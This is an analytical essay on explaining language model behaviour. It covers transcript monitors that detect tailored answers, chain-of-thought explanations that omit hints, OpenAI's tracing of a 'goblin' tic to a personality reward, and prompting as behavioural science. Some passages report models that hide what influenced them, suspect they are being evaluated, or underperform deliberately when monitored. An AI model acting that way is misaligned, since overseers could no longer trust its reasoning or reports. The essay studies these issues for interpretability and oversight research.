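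A monitor that reads the whole transcript could still notice the tailoring without an explicit statement of it. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna score transcripts for signs of tailoring. Its scores would correctly rank an answer that followed a preference above one that did not about 71 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Access to the reasoning added at most two percentage points.

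Zaman and Srivastava think researchers have been too quick to call such reasoning unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced a large computation, so an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They replaced each explanation that did not mention the hint with three dots. With one small Llama model and one kind of hint, this changed 60 per cent of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers. When they asked for 16 explanations of each answer, Gemma 3 4B mentioned a professor's suggestion at least once nearly 90 per cent of the time. Two other models stayed below 50 per cent, and extra attempts made little difference with two other kinds of hint.

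This is a good reason not to dismiss the reasoning altogether, but it does little to help someone with a single log work out what in the prompt changed the answer. An incomplete explanation can mislead that reader as much as a false one. If it omits the professor's suggestion, the reader will wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without that suggestion.

### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

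OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes in unusual detail an unwanted habit that involved a prompt, a reward and fine-tuning data. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52 per cent. The words appeared in metaphors, and the increase did not seem alarming at first. They became more common still with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in answers to users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy.

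The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times that of all other responses ((66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5)). A difference that large made the personality an obvious candidate for the cause, but the comparison isn't a clean deletion test, because people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask about different things.

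OpenAI thought that Nerdy's system prompt partly explained the habit. The prompt describes an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and requires the model to acknowledge and enjoy the strangeness of the world. The parts OpenAI quotes do not mention goblins or any other creature. Someone who read them could have predicted playful language, but would have had no reason to expect goblins in particular.

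OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that models had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures. OpenAI had wanted a playful style but had not intended to favour this way of being playful.

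OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit spread to answers without the prompt. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. OpenAI thinks that later training can reinforce such habits when developers reuse a model's own answers as fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics. OpenAI does not report training the same model without the reward, which would have been the most direct test. The reward is a likely cause of the habit, but the evidence does not show how much of it the reward produced.

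OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and although it never launched with Nerdy, it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 had. When employees noticed the habit in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the agent's prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quotes the instruction, which appears twice and forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant to the user's query.

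Anyone can read the instruction about goblins and test it, because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without those lines. If goblins then reappear in the output, the instruction explains their earlier absence, but not why the model needed the instruction. Gizmodo could not tell why the rule mattered so much, and considered whether the words might be there to detect attacks on the prompt. An OpenAI employee partly confirmed that the rule was a response to the model's overuse of "goblin". The prompt described this symptom in plain English but gave no indication of its likely cause, a reward for a personality that GPT-5.5 did not have.

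### Prompting as behavioural science

Holtzman and Tan argue that experiments with prompts are nevertheless a proper way to explain models, much as behavioural science is for animals and people. They write that if we discovered an intelligent alien species, we could learn things by playing card games with it that would be hard to learn by dissection. They distinguish such experiments from prompt engineering, in which a developer tries different wordings until one works, without asking why. A scientific claim about prompts must be one that an experiment could refute, such as the claim that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics problems.

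One of their examples comes close to meeting both requirements for an explanation. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Without examining any weights, McCoy and colleagues found that a model could handle shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did much worse with others. The experiment shows that changing the shift can change the result, and it lets a reader predict how the model will do on a new cipher. The model had probably seen many more examples of the common shifts in training, which would help explain the difference.

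Holtzman and Tan also think that critics of prompting ask too much of an explanation. In their view, the only fully faithful explanation of an answer is the entire computation that produced it, which would be useless to a person.

Critics can object that experiments with prompts leave the internal mechanism unexplained. Holtzman and Tan largely accept this. They borrow David Marr's distinction between what a system does and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. They think prompting is best at revealing what a model does, while studies of weights and activations are best at showing how its parts do it. In one such study, Nanda and colleagues worked out how small networks did modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock face. The networks turned numbers into rotations around a circle and combined them. Later work found that networks can learn different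 procedures for the same task, and experiments on answers alone cannot reveal this difference between two networks that answer every question the same way.

This difference doesn't matter for many purposes, such as predicting the next answer, since both networks would be equally predictable. It matters when a model is given a case unlike any the experimenters tried, because two procedures that agreed on every test might then disagree, with a hidden trigger as the extreme case.

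Holtzman and Tan also claim that models are easier to study than people because they show no observer effects, which are changes in behaviour caused by being studied. That claim is harder to defend in 2026. In one condition of the tests by Gema and colleagues, 14.1 per cent of Kimi K2.6's transcripts showed signs that the model suspected it was being evaluated. Excluding these transcripts barely changed the results, but Gema and colleagues cite work by Li and Siegel in which telling models about monitoring changed how they behaved on a test of deliberate underperformance.

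The goblin investigation began much as Holtzman and Tan would recommend. People noticed an odd pattern in the answers and compared conditions until they traced it to one personality. Experiments on the finished model could have shown that the Nerdy prompt increased mentions of goblins, but they probably would not have identified the reward. OpenAI found it by checking how the reward had scored answers from training.
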